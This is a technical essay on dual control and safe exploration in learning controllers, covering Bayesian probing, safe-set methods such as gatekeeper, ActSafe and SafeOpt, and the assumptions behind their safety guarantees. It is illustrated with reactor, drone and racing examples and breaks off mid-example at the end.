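Suppose a shop's familiar price earns 0.45 per customer on average, while a new price earns 1 if the customer buys. The shop initially considers every purchase probability equally likely, and discounts future earnings by a factor of 0.9 per customer. The optimal policy is to try the new price and abandon it if the first two customers refuse. If the true purchase probability is 70%, 9% of such shops will abandon the new price after two refusals and never learn that it was better.

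In *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, Easley and Kiefer (1988) proved for a more general problem that an optimal Bayesian controller's beliefs always settle down, but not necessarily on the truth. Beliefs can stop changing wherever the action that seems best produces no data that would change them. This can happen on the hidden line in the reactor. Suppose the controller's belief is spread over several pairs of a and b on that line, and the usual setting of 0.9 is best on average. The controller will probe only if the expected improvement, after discounting, outweighs the disturbance.

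A controller that plans for the worst case instead of using a prior may also stop probing. Rantzer (2026), in *Minimax optimal dual control*, derives an explicit controller that minimises the cost under the worst disturbances and parameters within set limits. Once it has collected enough data, it becomes an ordinary certainty-equivalent controller. That is sensible for the unchanging systems in the theorem, but if the plant changed afterwards, the change could go undetected.

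All of these endings are acceptable if only the agent's expected reward matters, but they can leave errors about the neglected action undetected.

### Rare disasters and lost probing

The value of a discovery depends on the cost function. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 1% probability that the reactor has changed from a = 0.75, b = 0.5 to a = 1.2, b = 1. A test of 1,380 steps with pushes of 0.2 adds about 30 units in total to the running cost of x² + 0.215u². If the change has happened, detecting it allows a better controller setting that saves 0.026 units a step. Because the change is only 1% likely, the expected saving would take about 120,000 steps to offset the cost of the test.

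Suppose there is also a 1% chance that the controller drops out at some point. In the changed plant, this would cause a million units of damage, which the engineer could prevent if warned. The expected benefit of the test rises by 0.01 × 0.01 × 1,000,000, or 100 units, which makes the test worth running at once. A dual controller whose cost function leaves out this damage would put the test off or never run it, even though its solution would be optimal for the problem it was given.

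Approximations can remove the probing effect even when the cost function is right. Heirung and colleagues point out that a controller can only learn passively if it is derived by solving the Bellman equation as though the model probabilities will stay constant. Baltussen and colleagues add that controllers based on Gaussian processes often fix the uncertainty before optimising the plan, so no planned action appears to reduce it.

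Approximations that do probe can probe badly. Bar-Shalom and Tse tested an algorithm that estimated the value of future information. It did well in Case IV, with a push of 2.40 and a cost of 18.70, but in the other six cases its cost was higher than that of the cautious rule that didn't account for future learning. Klenske and Hennig note that the term "dual control" now covers both the exact idea and methods that approximate it to varying degrees, so an operator can't tell from the name alone how much a controller will probe.

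### A hypothesis with zero prior probability

The most serious gap is in the prior, because Heirung and colleagues assume that a true model exists and is always among the candidates. If it isn't, Bayes' rule can't add it. A hypothesis's new probability is proportional to its old probability times the probability it gave the data, so a model left out of the candidates keeps a probability of zero.

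An optimal controller also has no reason to probe solely for a fault that its prior excludes. The Bellman equation weights each possible outcome by its probability under the current belief, so the expected benefit of such a probe is exactly zero. Even the slightest disturbance or wear from the probe is then enough to rule it out.

Engineers assign zero probability to some hypotheses when they choose the form of a model, usually without meaning to. The tank model, for example, treats b as constant, so it gives no probability to the pump weakening next month. The variance P can only fall, and the controller has less reason to probe as it does. If the model let b drift, each step would add back some variance, and the controller would have a reason to test the pump again.

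The jammed valve from the third section is harder to include. Suppose the effect of a command u is modeled as b times u, where b has a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.01. A command of 7 then has an effect of only 5 because the valve is stuck at that limit. With noise of variance 1, the update lowers the estimate of b to 0.91 and cuts its variance by a third. The controller now underestimates the effect of small commands, which still work perfectly, and is more certain than before. P′ depends on the size of the command but not on its result, so no result, however surprising, can make this controller less certain.

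A Gaussian process is a broader prior that stays uncertain wherever it has no data, so a controller that uses one to model the effect of commands would assign some value to trying a command of 7. But every prior still excludes some possibilities. The process in the spring experiment depends only on the weight's position, so it gives no probability to an actuator that fails only at large forces. An engineer who wants to test for such a fault has to schedule the probe separately, and the controller will calculate that the probe worsens performance and has no benefit.

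## Probing within guaranteed safety constraints

The commands that would expose a jammed valve could also overheat the reactor. A dual controller treats overheating as one cost among several, so it may accept a small risk of it in exchange for information. Engineers often have limits that they can't trade away like this, such as a maximum temperature or a minimum distance from a wall. They then want to learn as much as they can about the system while keeping

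x(t) in X and u(t) in U at every step t

where X is the set of permitted states and U the set of permitted actions. If the disturbances and the unknown parameters have known limits, a method can guarantee this with certainty. Other methods guarantee it with probability at least 1 − δ, where the engineer chooses a small δ such as 0.01.

A probe can leave a system within its safety limits but unable to stay there. For example, a car can be a permitted distance from a wall and still be going too fast to stop. Safe probing therefore requires both a check of the probe's immediate effect and a backup policy that can keep the system within its limits from wherever the probe leaves it.

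### How the safe set grows

The engineer starts with a policy known to be safe and a plausible-model set, which contains every model that the assumptions and the data so far have not ruled out. The engineer runs a probe only if it would be safe under every model in that set. The actions or policies that pass this test form the safe set. Each probe's outcome rules out some of the models, and the safe set grows because later probes need to be safe under fewer models.

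Suppose the reactor's noise never exceeds 1 in either direction, and its temperature must stay within 5 units of the target. Ordinary operation has shown that 0.3 of each deviation carries over to the next step. That leaves the whole hidden line of models, and the engineer assumes that b is somewhere between 0.5 and 2. If the controller adds a push d to its ordinary action, then

x(t+1) = 0.3 x(t) + b d + e(t)

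The ordinary controller without a push is a safe starting policy. From any deviation up to 5, the next deviation is at most 0.3 × 5 + 1 = 2.5, whatever the value of b. The same controller can serve as the backup policy, so the engineer only has to check that the temperature stays within its limit at the step after a push. Since b could be as large as 2, the condition is

0.3|x| + 2|d| + 1 ≤ 5

At x = 0, this allows a push of up to 2. An engineer who trusted the false model, with b = 0.5, would have allowed a push of 8. In the plant, where b = 1, that push would have produced a deviation between 7 and 9.

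Suppose the engineer applies a push of 2 and the deviation becomes 2.4. The noise contributed at most 1 in either direction, so 2b is between 1.4 and 3.4, and b is between 0.7 and 1.7. The largest safe push is now 4/1.7, or about 2.35. The table continues the example, with each probe starting from x = 0.

| Probe | Plausible b before | Largest safe push | Observed deviation | Plausible b after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
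| 1 | 0.50 to 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.4 | 0.70 to 1.70 |
| 2 | 0.70 to 1.70 | 2.35 | 1.9 | 0.70 to 1.23 |
| 3 | 0.70 to 1.23 | 3.24 | 2.9 | 0.70 to 1.20 |

The largest safe push in this plant is 4. The certified limit can't exceed 4 as long as the plausible range contains the true value of b. Hu and colleagues' adaptive probe lacked this protection because it relied on a single estimated model.

### Why blocking unsafe actions is not enough

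A simpler approach is to let any learning algorithm choose the actions and add a safety filter that replaces proposed actions that could be unsafe. *ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija et al., 2024) notes that such a filter is easy to add to an off-the-shelf algorithm, but warns that the resulting exploration can be arbitrarily bad.

Suppose a learning algorithm for the reactor proposes random pushes of +3 or −3. Since b could be as large as 2, the filter rejects them all and applies the ordinary action instead. No push reaches the plant, so the plausible range of b stays at 0.5 to 2, and the filter keeps rejecting the same pushes. The temperature never exceeds its limit, but the data are no more informative than those from ordinary operation.

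A less strict filter could replace each proposed action with the nearest safe one. Pushes of 2 would then reach the plant and narrow the range of b. But if the algorithm proposed pushes of 2, 3 and 4 to test whether the response is curved, the filter would turn all three into 2. The analyst also has to record the action that the plant received. A response of 2 to a push recorded as 3 would suggest that b is 0.67 instead of 1.

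To avoid these problems, a method has to search for informative actions within the safe set, rather than choose actions without regard to safety and then filter out the unsafe ones.

### Gatekeeper: a probe with a way back

In *A Formal gatekeeper Framework for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration*, Naveed, Agrawal and Panagou (2025) apply this idea to a quadrotor drone that has to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. The drone's drag coefficient, which determines how strongly the air slows it down, is unknown. The method assumes that the unknown parameters and the disturbances lie within known limits, and that the drone can measure its full state, including position and velocity.

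At each planning time, the planner first computes a backup trajectory to the goal. It then calculates a tube around this path, containing every state the drone could be in at each moment, given any plausible drag coefficient and any permitted disturbances. A feedback controller keeps the drone inside the tube by steering it back towards the path. The whole tube has to avoid the obstacles, so the path must leave a wide margin around them when drag is very uncertain.

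The planner then generates informative candidates, which depart from the backup for 2 seconds, 4 seconds, 6 seconds and so on before rejoining it. Each candidate minimises

mission cost − γ log det G

Here G is the matrix from the definition of persistent excitation, calculated over the candidate's duration, and γ is the weight given to information. If the motion leaves some combination of parameters untested, the determinant of G is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity, so the formula favours motion that tests every combination.

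The planner generates the candidates without checking them for safety, then builds a tube around each one and rejects any whose tube could leave the safe region.

The remaining candidates must then pass a budget check. Suppose the original backup plan needed 100 units and the budget is 110. The drone has used 30 units so far, and the backup would use another 70 from here. A candidate that uses 18 units over a stretch where the backup would use 12 brings the expected total to 106, so it passes. One that uses 24 over the same stretch brings the total to 112 and fails.

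Finally, the planner scores each remaining candidate by multiplying the predicted reduction in uncertainty by exp(−λT), where T is the candidate's duration and λ sets how strongly the score favors early information. With λ = 0.1 per second, a candidate that narrows the plausible range by 0.3 in 2 seconds scores 0.25, and one that narrows it by 0.4 in 6 seconds scores 0.22. The drone commits to the candidate with the highest score. If no candidate has passed, it follows the backup for the shortest interval. It then uses its new measurements to rule out parameter values, computes a new backup and starts again.

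The predicted reduction comes from the limit on disturbances. Two drag coefficients can both be consistent with a flight only if the accelerations they predict never differ by more than twice the largest possible disturbance. Because drag grows with the square of speed, if disturbances are at most 0.1 metres per second squared, a flight at 1 metre per second rules out coefficients more than 0.2 from the true value, and a flight at 2 metres per second rules out those more than 0.05 from it. Faster flight is therefore more informative, but it also makes the drag force more uncertain and the tube wider.

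Naveed and colleagues prove that the committed plans satisfy the safety constraints and stay within the budget. The proof assumes that the first backup fits the budget, that the drone stays inside each committed tube, and that ruling out models never makes the backup use more of the budget.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the drone learns anything. If every candidate fails the checks, the drone flies its backup to the goal and learns only what that flight reveals. The method also sets no minimum for the predicted reduction in uncertainty, so the drone can commit to a candidate that would reveal very little. Naveed and colleagues leave to future work the question of whether the information will improve the mission's later performance.

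In the first simulation, the drone flew one informative 6-second segment, which shrank the plausible range of the drag coefficient by 88%. The mission cost was 82.5% of that for a drone that always followed the original backup. The narrower tube allowed more direct flight, which more than made up for the probing.

The second simulation had two drag coefficients and a narrow corridor. The first coefficient's range shrank from 0–0.50 to 0–0.33, and the second's from 0–0.80 to 0.25–0.34. Many informative candidates failed the safety check in the corridor, which Naveed and colleagues say is why the first range narrowed only modestly. The cost was 81.3% of the baseline.

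Computing a backup took between 0.1 and 1 second, and generating a candidate typically took a few hundred milliseconds. That is fast enough for a planner that works in 2-second blocks, but not for one that has to react at every control step.

### What active probing adds to passive learning

The baseline in those simulations did not learn, so the savings could have come from any kind of learning. *Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (Naveed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compares its method with passive learning, which updates the plausible range from ordinary flight data. It also tests a controller that adds a weighted information bonus to its cost function, like the explicit dual controllers in the previous section. The table gives the mission cost as a percentage of the cost without learning.

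| Task | Passive learning | Information bonus | Gatekeeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor, first course | 70.9 | 91.3 | 64.1 |
| Quadrotor, second course | 78.2 | 81.5 | 77.7 |
| Quadrotor, third course | 78.2 | 80.8 | 77.2 |
| Car racing | 14.9 | 15.3 | 14.5 |

Gatekeeper performed best every time, but outside the first course it was barely ahead of passive learning. In the race, a lap took 245 seconds without learning, 77.1 with passive learning and 76.4 with gatekeeper. Each method has only one figure, with no measure of variation between runs, so these small differences are weak evidence for active probing. Ordinary flying and driving already revealed most of what mattered, since passive learning alone narrowed the plausible range by at least 98% in every task.

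The exploration budget hardly mattered either. On the first course, the planner used none of it because it predicted that its informative segments would have no higher cost than the backup. In the other tasks, it used between 0.6% and 8%. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about how the method performs when useful probes need a large share of the budget.

With a positive information bonus, the racing controller spent between 71 and 76 seconds of each lap on informative driving, compared with 10.5 seconds for gatekeeper. The largest bonus narrowed the range of the tyres' friction coefficient by 99.99%, slightly more than gatekeeper did, but the extra precision had no practical use and the lap took 81.6 seconds.

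The follow-up also strengthens the condition for returning to the backup path. The 2025 definition required the planned informative path to meet the planned backup path. Naveed and colleagues point out that this doesn't ensure the real drone can safely rejoin the backup, because it may be some distance off its planned path. They now require the whole informative tube to fit inside the backup tube when the drone switches back.

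### Certificates from simulated runs

Because a racing car near the limit of its grip has no backup that is safe by construction, Naveed and colleagues use a backup that follows the ordinary racing plan for a while and then switches to a slow policy that tracks the centre of the road. They test each candidate and its backup in 1,000 simulated runs, drawing the friction coefficient and the disturbances at random from their plausible ranges. A run fails if the car breaks a constraint or doesn't reach the centre line by the end.

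The planner tests a policy in 1,000 runs and calculates an upper limit on its probability of failure from the number of failures. It makes up to 64 such tests at each planning time and accepts a 5% chance that at least one of the limits is too low, which allows a 1 in 1,280 chance for each test. A policy with no failures gets a limit of 0.713%, because a policy with that probability of failure would have about a 1 in 1,280 chance of completing all 1,000 runs without one. The limit is 4.1% with 22 failures and 9.4% with 66. The planner accepts a policy if its limit is below a tolerance that the engineer chooses.

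Naveed and colleagues tried three tolerances on a slippery road with a friction coefficient of 0.45. The plausible range for the coefficient at that moment was 0.45 to 0.58. With a tolerance of 1%, the planner chose a policy that had not failed in any simulation, and the car stayed within its limits throughout the eight-second test. With tolerances of 5% and 10%, it chose policies with 22 and 66 simulated failures, and both times the tyre forces exceeded their limits.

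Two violations in two tests are consistent with failure limits of 4.1% and 9.4% because the real road was at the most slippery end of the plausible range. If all 22 failures came from the lowest friction values, that policy would fail on any road with a friction coefficient below about 0.453, including the test road. The tube method requires safety under every plausible model. The sampling method only limits the failure probability averaged over those models, so it can accept a policy that is certain to fail under the true one.

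The certificate also covers only one planning decision. If each of 100 decisions had an independent 1% chance of failure, at least one would fail in 63% of runs. The tube method avoids this problem because its guarantee covers the whole mission.

### ActSafe: exploring a set of safe policies

Gatekeeper requires equations for the system's dynamics in which only some parameters are unknown. ActSafe (As et al.) is for systems without such equations. It learns the dynamics with a Gaussian process and uses the uncertainty of its predictions to choose informative policies and to decide which policies are safe.

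The approach builds on SafeOpt, an algorithm that Yanan Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015. SafeOpt searches for a system's best setting by trying only settings that a Gaussian process predicts to be safe with high confidence. Researchers later used the idea to tune controllers on real machines, but As and colleagues note that keeping an explicit list of safe policies works only for simple controllers with a few parameters.

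ActSafe works in episodes, which are runs of T steps from the same kind of starting state. After n episodes, the Gaussian process gives a mean prediction μₙ and an uncertainty σₙ for every state and action. The plausible models f are those that satisfy

|f(x, u) − μₙ(x, u)| ≤ βₙ σₙ(x, u) for all x and u

and also satisfied this condition after every earlier episode. For systems with several state variables, the condition applies to each one. The factor βₙ makes the band wide enough to contain the true dynamics after every episode, with probability at least 1 − δ.

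A known function assigns a cost to unsafe events, for instance one unit for each collision, and the engineer sets a limit d on the expected total for an episode. ActSafe calculates the pessimistic cost Pₙ(π) of a policy π, which is its highest expected cost under any plausible model. A new policy π joins the safe set if there is a policy π′ already in the set for which

Pₙ(π′) + D(π, π′) ≤ d

Here D is an upper limit on how much the expected cost could rise when the system switches from π′ to π. It depends on how quickly the cost and the dynamics can change with the action.

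ActSafe runs the policy in the safe set whose predicted path has the most total uncertainty across its states and actions. It predicts each path with whichever plausible model makes that total largest, so its estimate of how much it can learn is optimistic, even though its safety estimates are pessimistic. The new data narrow the band, which lowers the pessimistic costs and lets more policies into the safe set.

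An algorithm that pursued only reward could settle on the best policy in the initial safe set and never collect the data needed to certify a better one outside it as safe. ActSafe therefore explores for a fixed number of episodes before pursuing reward.

### What the ActSafe theorem promises

As and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, ActSafe keeps the expected cost within the limit d in every episode. They also prove that, after enough exploration, it finds a policy whose reward is within ε of the best it could reach in a given number of expansions of the safe set.

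The theorem assumes that the engineer starts with at least one safe policy and that the noise is independent and Gaussian. It also assumes that the true dynamics change smoothly with the state and the action, and that their complexity, measured by the Gaussian process's kernel, is below a known bound. The kernel is a function that determines how strongly the outcome in one situation informs the prediction for another. If the bound is too low, the band may not contain the true dynamics.

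The theorem limits an average, so it doesn't rule out violations at individual steps. Suppose the limit is an average of 25 collisions per episode. A policy could meet it with 25 collisions in every episode, or with 500 in one episode out of 20 and none in the rest. A limit of zero would rule out violations, but Gaussian noise usually leaves a small chance of one, so no policy could meet that limit exactly.

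The amount of exploration in the theorem is also far from practical. The number of episodes grows at least with the sixth power of the episode's length, so doubling the length multiplies it by at least 64. For episodes of 100 steps, the sixth power alone is a trillion. This number is an upper bound, and the algorithm could need far fewer episodes.

The rule for adding policies is just as conservative. Suppose an episode has 100 steps, each step can cost at most one unit, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. Suppose also that a change in the action changes the cost and the next state by at most the same amount. If two policies differ by 0.001 at each step, D is about 100, the highest possible cost. To limit the rise to 5 units, the policies could differ by only about 0.00005 at each step.

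As and colleagues acknowledge that the theoretical algorithm is hard to implement, so in practice they accept any policy whose highest expected cost under the current band is at most d. This rule is still safe if the band contains the true dynamics, and it doesn't require a list of safe policies.

### ActSafe in experiments

The first experiments used Gaussian processes to learn to control a pendulum and a pole balanced on a cart. The pendulum had a speed limit, and the cart had to stay near the centre of its track. After ten episodes of exploration, ActSafe planned how to swing the pendulum or the pole upright. According to As and colleagues, it incurred no safety costs while learning. A version without pessimism and OPAX, an algorithm that explores without regard to safety, both incurred safety costs but achieved higher final rewards than ActSafe.

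Even these runs only approximated the method that the proof covers. The program penalised predicted violations instead of forbidding them, and it took the worst of a sample of simulated paths instead of the worst case over all plausible models. The result shows that pessimism can work in small problems, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that this approximation will work.

The image-based version is further from the theory. It trains several neural networks on camera images, and each network compresses the images into an internal state and predicts how that state will change. The networks' disagreement replaces the Gaussian process's uncertainty. The program multiplies this disagreement by a weight and adds it to the predicted safety cost. As and colleagues treat the weight as a setting to tune, so nothing guarantees that the sum is at least the true cost.

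A newly initialised network can't predict which actions are safe. In the experiments, each run therefore began with 200,000 steps of data collection, about 4% of its 5 million steps, during which violations didn't count. For a real robot, an engineer would have to collect this data under supervision or in a simulator.

After this period, ActSafe violated the constraints much less than three competing algorithms in simulated navigation tasks, though it performed slightly worse at the tasks than one of them, LAMBDA. In three harder tasks where rewards were rare, it did much better than a version that explored only for reward, and broke its safety limit only once in one of the tasks.

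As and colleagues also trained the system for 300,000 steps in one simulated environment, then changed the strength of its motors or the damping of the floor. This resembles a case where a world model is accurate at deployment but later becomes outdated. After the change, the system didn't always stay safe without pessimism and the optimiser that ActSafe uses to enforce its constraints. Using both made it safer, though pessimism sometimes reduced performance.

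Safety constraints don't always slow learning. In another task with a cart and a pole, ActSafe found a good policy after a million steps of exploration. OPAX, which could also explore unsafe states, failed after a million steps but succeeded after 1.25 million. As and colleagues explain that the constraint kept ActSafe in a smaller region, which happened to contain the rewarding states. If those states had been outside the safe region, the constraint would have hindered learning.

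### Comparing the guarantees

A guarantee of safety with 99% probability can mean very different things in different methods. *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli, 2025) studies systems with continuous random disturbances, such as a drone in turbulent air. Its method requires the state to be safe with probability at least 1 − ε at each moment, which is weaker than requiring the whole run to be safe with that probability.

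Suppose a run has 100 separate moments and the state must be safe with 99% probability at each. This requirement is met if failures are independent and have a 1% probability at each moment, but then only 37% of runs are safe throughout. It is also met if the same 1% of runs are unsafe at every moment, in which case 99% of runs are safe throughout.

The method learns from repeated runs how the state evolves, how likely the state is to be safe, and how likely the system is to end in a state from which the operator can reset it. It calculates a cautious lower estimate of each of these two probabilities. Among the control settings for which both estimates are high enough, it tries the one with the greatest uncertainty. It stops when the greatest remaining uncertainty falls below a threshold.

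The repeated runs must all start from the same distribution of states, which is more practical for some systems than others. Brogat-Motte and colleagues note that operators can often reset a batch chemical reactor only in the early phases, before irreversible reactions occur. Like ActSafe, their method requires a bound on the complexity of the functions it learns. An engineer who doesn't know the bound can choose a generous one, which preserves safety but slows exploration.

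In *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025) remove the need for resets. They also use a Gaussian process, but they assume that the noise has a known limit and require the constraints to hold at every step of a single continuous run. The whole run is safe with probability at least 1 − δ, because a step can be unsafe only if the true dynamics lie outside the confidence band.

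Each plan must satisfy the constraints and end in a known safe region under every plausible model, and it must reach an informative state under at least one of those models. The system must be able to return to the safe region, but it doesn't have to do so after each probe.

The true dynamics may differ from the model that predicted the informative state, so the system may never reach that state. Prajapat and colleagues explain that the system learns something either way. If it follows the predicted path, it collects data at the informative state. If it departs significantly from the path, the discrepancy shows that the chosen model was wrong. In the reactor, a planner could choose b = 0.5 and predict that a push of 2 will raise the temperature by 1 on average. If the temperature rises by 2.4, the planner can rule out b = 0.5.

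| Method | Safety guarantee | Scope | Resets needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gatekeeper with tubes | All constraints hold with certainty | The whole mission | No |
| Gatekeeper with simulated runs | Failure probability below a tolerance, averaged over plausible models | One planning decision | No |
| ActSafe | Expected cost within a limit, with probability at least 1 − δ | All episodes | Yes |
| Brogat-Motte and colleagues | State safe with probability at least 1 − ε at each moment | Each run | Yes |
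| Prajapat and colleagues | All constraints hold with probability at least 1 − δ | The whole run | No |

Unlike gatekeeper, the method of Prajapat and colleagues also guarantees how much the system will learn. Their goal, which they call maximum safe dynamics exploration, is to certify, after a limited number of model updates, every policy that is safe in the real system by a margin of at least ε, possibly with a few extra steps first to reach the policy's starting point. The engineer can make ε as small as desired if there is no noise. Otherwise, ε has a minimum that grows in proportion to the noise limit, so some policies that only just satisfy the constraints may remain uncertified however long the system explores.

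The guarantee covers only policies reachable from certified ones by gradual changes, with every intermediate policy also safe. Suppose a drone can pass a pillar on either side, but its certified routes all go to the left. Gradually shifting one of these routes to the right would produce routes that hit the pillar. The theory therefore doesn't guarantee that the drone will ever certify a route on the right, even if that side is safe.

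## When the safety guarantee rests on the model being tested

The methods in the previous section certify a probe as safe before anyone runs it, and every certificate depends on assumptions about the system. As and colleagues call safe exploration without any assumptions an ill-posed problem. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, likewise state that nobody can certify a policy without assuming some structure in the unknown dynamics. But the purpose of a probe is to find out whether beliefs about the system are wrong. A sceptic could therefore argue that safe probing is circular:

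1. An engineer can certify a probe as safe only by making assumptions about the system.
2. A probe tests the world model only if some possible outcome would contradict the model.
3. The assumptions behind the certificate include the world model.
4. Therefore, if a probe refutes the model, its certificate relied on a false assumption and the probe may have been unsafe.

On this argument, the certificate fails in exactly the cases the probe is meant to detect. In the reactor, the false model would have allowed a push of 8. That push would also have refuted the model, but only by taking the temperature well past its limit.

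### Assuming less than the model claims

The main reply is that the certificate can rest on a weaker assumption than the world model being correct, such as the true model being somewhere in a set of plausible models that includes the world model and its rivals. The reactor's first certified push, for example, was safe for every b between 0.5 and 2. Its outcome ruled out the false model's value of 0.5, but the certificate was still valid because the true value of 1 was in that range.

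This answers the argument as stated, but the weaker assumptions still need support. In the reactor, the engineer assumed a range for b, a noise limit of 1, and an effect proportional to the size of the push. If any of these is false, a certified probe can break the temperature limit. The methods that use Gaussian processes don't need a proportional effect, but they do need a limit on the unknown function's complexity, and there is good evidence that engineers don't know this limit in practice.

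### A bound that engineers can't derive

The function's norm, which depends on the kernel, measures its complexity. For one simple kernel, and for functions that start at zero, the squared norm is the integral of the squared slope over the whole range, so a bound on the norm limits the function's total steepness over that range.

Suppose there is no noise, a push of 1 raises the temperature by 1, and a push of 2 raises it by 2. Any curve through these points has a squared norm of at least 2. If the engineer assumes that the norm is at most 2, the squared norm is at most 4. That leaves at most 2 for the curve beyond a push of 2, so a push of 3 can raise the temperature by at most about 3.4. With a safe limit of 4 on the rise, the engineer certifies this push as safe. But if the true curve has a slope of 3 beyond a push of 2, the temperature rises by 5. The true squared norm over this range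 is 11, which the engineer could not have learned from the earlier data.

Finite data provide only a lower bound on the RKHS norm, so they can refute an assumed upper bound but can't confirm it (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026, *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*). Prior knowledge doesn't help much either. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of the norm and found no way to turn realistic engineering knowledge into a number, except in trivial cases.

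Fiedler and colleagues also tested what happens when β, the factor that sets the width of the Gaussian process's band, is wrong. Their experiments used SafeOpt to look for the best setting while keeping performance above a safety threshold. A valid β is the norm bound plus a term for noise, but every implementation they knew of used a rule of thumb instead, such as β = 2. In a first test on random functions with a norm of 10, the band for β = 2 failed to contain the whole function in 27% of data sets on average.

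They then ran each version of the algorithm 10,000 times on each of 100 functions, again with a norm of 10. The last row shows LoSBO, their alternative to SafeOpt. Final performance is how far the chosen setting was above the safety threshold, as a percentage of the maximum possible.

| Basis for safety | Runs that never started | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
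|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule of thumb, β = 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| Norm bound of 2.5 (too low) | 3.16% | 0.86% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| Norm bound of 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| Norm bound of 20 (too high) | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 90.90% |

With the low norm bound, the average rate of unsafe runs looks acceptable, because the algorithm was set to allow them with a probability of 1%. But the guarantee is supposed to hold for every function, and an engineer's only machine could have the worst function. A very high bound isn't a solution either, because even doubling the correct value stopped two-thirds of the runs from starting.

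A wrong kernel setting can also make a run unsafe. Fiedler and colleagues set the kernel's length scale, which determines how far each data point's influence extends, to four times its true value. They report unsafe behaviour in 12.57% of all runs, but in only 943 of 10,000 runs (9.43%) for the worst function. The overall rate can't exceed the rate for the worst function, so at least one of these figures must be wrong, though both are far above 1%.

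Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) conclude in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that nobody can currently ensure that SafeOpt and similar algorithms are safe in practice as long as their safety depends on a norm bound.

### A limit on the slope instead

LoSBO replaces the norm bound with a limit L on the function's slope and a limit E on the noise. If the engineer has tried setting x and measured a performance of y, a new setting x′ is allowed when

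y − E − L|x′ − x| ≥ h

where h is the safety threshold. For example, with y = 10, E = 1, L = 3 and h = 3, the engineer can move the setting by up to 2. The Gaussian process only chooses among the allowed settings, so a poor one can slow the search but can't make it unsafe.

The table shows no unsafe runs, but this is weak evidence for LoSBO because Fiedler and colleagues' theorem already guarantees safety under the tested conditions. They calculated the slope limit from the complete test function and added 10%, and the noise stayed within its limit. LoSBO also performed better than SafeOpt with the correct norm bound, which is more informative. The experiments don't show what happens if the slope limit is wrong.

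Engineers can at least discuss a slope limit in physical terms. Fiedler and colleagues suggest deriving it from physics or detailed simulations, and leave practitioners to judge each case. For instance, an energy balance could give an upper bound on how much one more unit of heating raises a reactor's temperature, provided the engineer has counted every source of heat.

In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) object that the slope and noise limits are also unknown, and that estimating the slope is about as hard as estimating the norm. Fiedler and colleagues rule out estimating it during a safety-critical run, because the trials needed for the estimate must already be safe.

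Smoothness is also most doubtful in unsafe regions, where it matters most. Tokmak and colleagues expect irregular behaviour mainly there, and give the example of a system in which each step multiplies the deviation by a constant *a*. If *a* is 0.9999, a deviation of 1 shrinks to about 0.00005 after 100,000 steps. If *a* is 1.0001, it grows to about 22,000. A slope limit that holds well for stable settings can therefore fail badly at the edge of stability.

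### Estimating the norm from data

Tokmak and colleagues estimate the norm instead of guessing it. Their algorithm generates 1,000 random functions that fit the data so far and uses a value near the top of their norms as the upper bound on the true norm. In a test on 200 artificial functions, the bound was too low for two of them, or 1%, while the theory allows up to 10%. In simulated robot tasks, SafeOpt often broke the safety limit when the guess was low and usually explored very little when it was high. In one task, a low guess led it to crash a lunar lander. The new algorithm stayed safe in these tasks and while tuning a controller for a real pendulum.

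The guarantee assumes that the norm of the true function comes from the same probability distribution as the norms of the random functions. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has access to the distribution that real functions come from. They also generated the 200 test functions in much the same way as the random ones, so the low failure rate is weak evidence of how often the method would underestimate the norm for a real machine.

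Wenzel and colleagues estimate the norm by fitting a curve to more and more closely spaced points, tracking how the curve's norm grows, and extrapolating. Where they could calculate the true norm, the estimates were within 1% of it. One estimate meant to be an upper bound came out too low, at 4.49873 instead of 4.49880.

Their method needs noise-free values on a dense grid, with up to 513 points for one variable and 6,561 for two, and every point must be safe to evaluate. That is reasonable for their main application, a control law for a chemical reactor, because a computer can evaluate the law anywhere without running the reactor. An engineer estimating the norm of a physical plant's response would have to try the dangerous actions too, which would make the argument circular again.

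### When no plausible model fits

Data can also refute the weaker assumptions. Prajapat et al. and As et al. keep only the models that have fit the data at every update so far, so the set of plausible models can become empty. If it does, at least one assumption is false, or the data are unlucky in a way that has probability at most δ under the theory.

If a certificate guarantees safety with certainty, this alarm will come no later than the first accident. Every model in the set predicts that a certified probe will stay within the limits, so a violation contradicts them all. But the alarm may not come until the accident happens.

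Suppose the noise in the reactor occasionally exceeds its assumed limit of 1. The engineer applies the first push of 2, the noise happens to be −1.8, and the deviation is only 0.2. The engineer concludes that b is between 0.5 and 0.6. This range no longer contains the true value of 1, but it is not empty, so there is no alarm. The largest certified push is now 4/0.6, or about 6.7. That push produces a deviation between 5.7 and 7.7 even if the noise stays within its limit. No value of b in the range fits this result, so the range becomes empty just as the temperature exceeds its limit of 5.

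Gaussian processes can fail in a similar way, because with fixed settings a surprising result moves the band but doesn't widen it.

An empty set also doesn't show which assumption is false. The engineer could raise the noise limit until some model fits again, but a high enough limit makes almost any model fit. The new limit needs its own justification, such as a separate test of the sensor.

### Two worlds that no certified probe can separate

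Even if every assumption is true, certified probes can leave an important question open. Suppose there are two possible reactors. In the first, the ordinary controller reduces every deviation x to 0.3x on average. The second behaves identically up to a deviation of 5, but above that a side reaction releases heat, and the next deviation is on average

1.5 + 3(x − 5)

A certified probe never takes the deviation above 5, and up to that point every possible record has the same probability under both reactors. More certified probing therefore provides no evidence for one reactor over the other.

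Now suppose a cooling failure pushes the deviation to 7 before the cooling comes back on. Without noise, the two reactors respond as follows:

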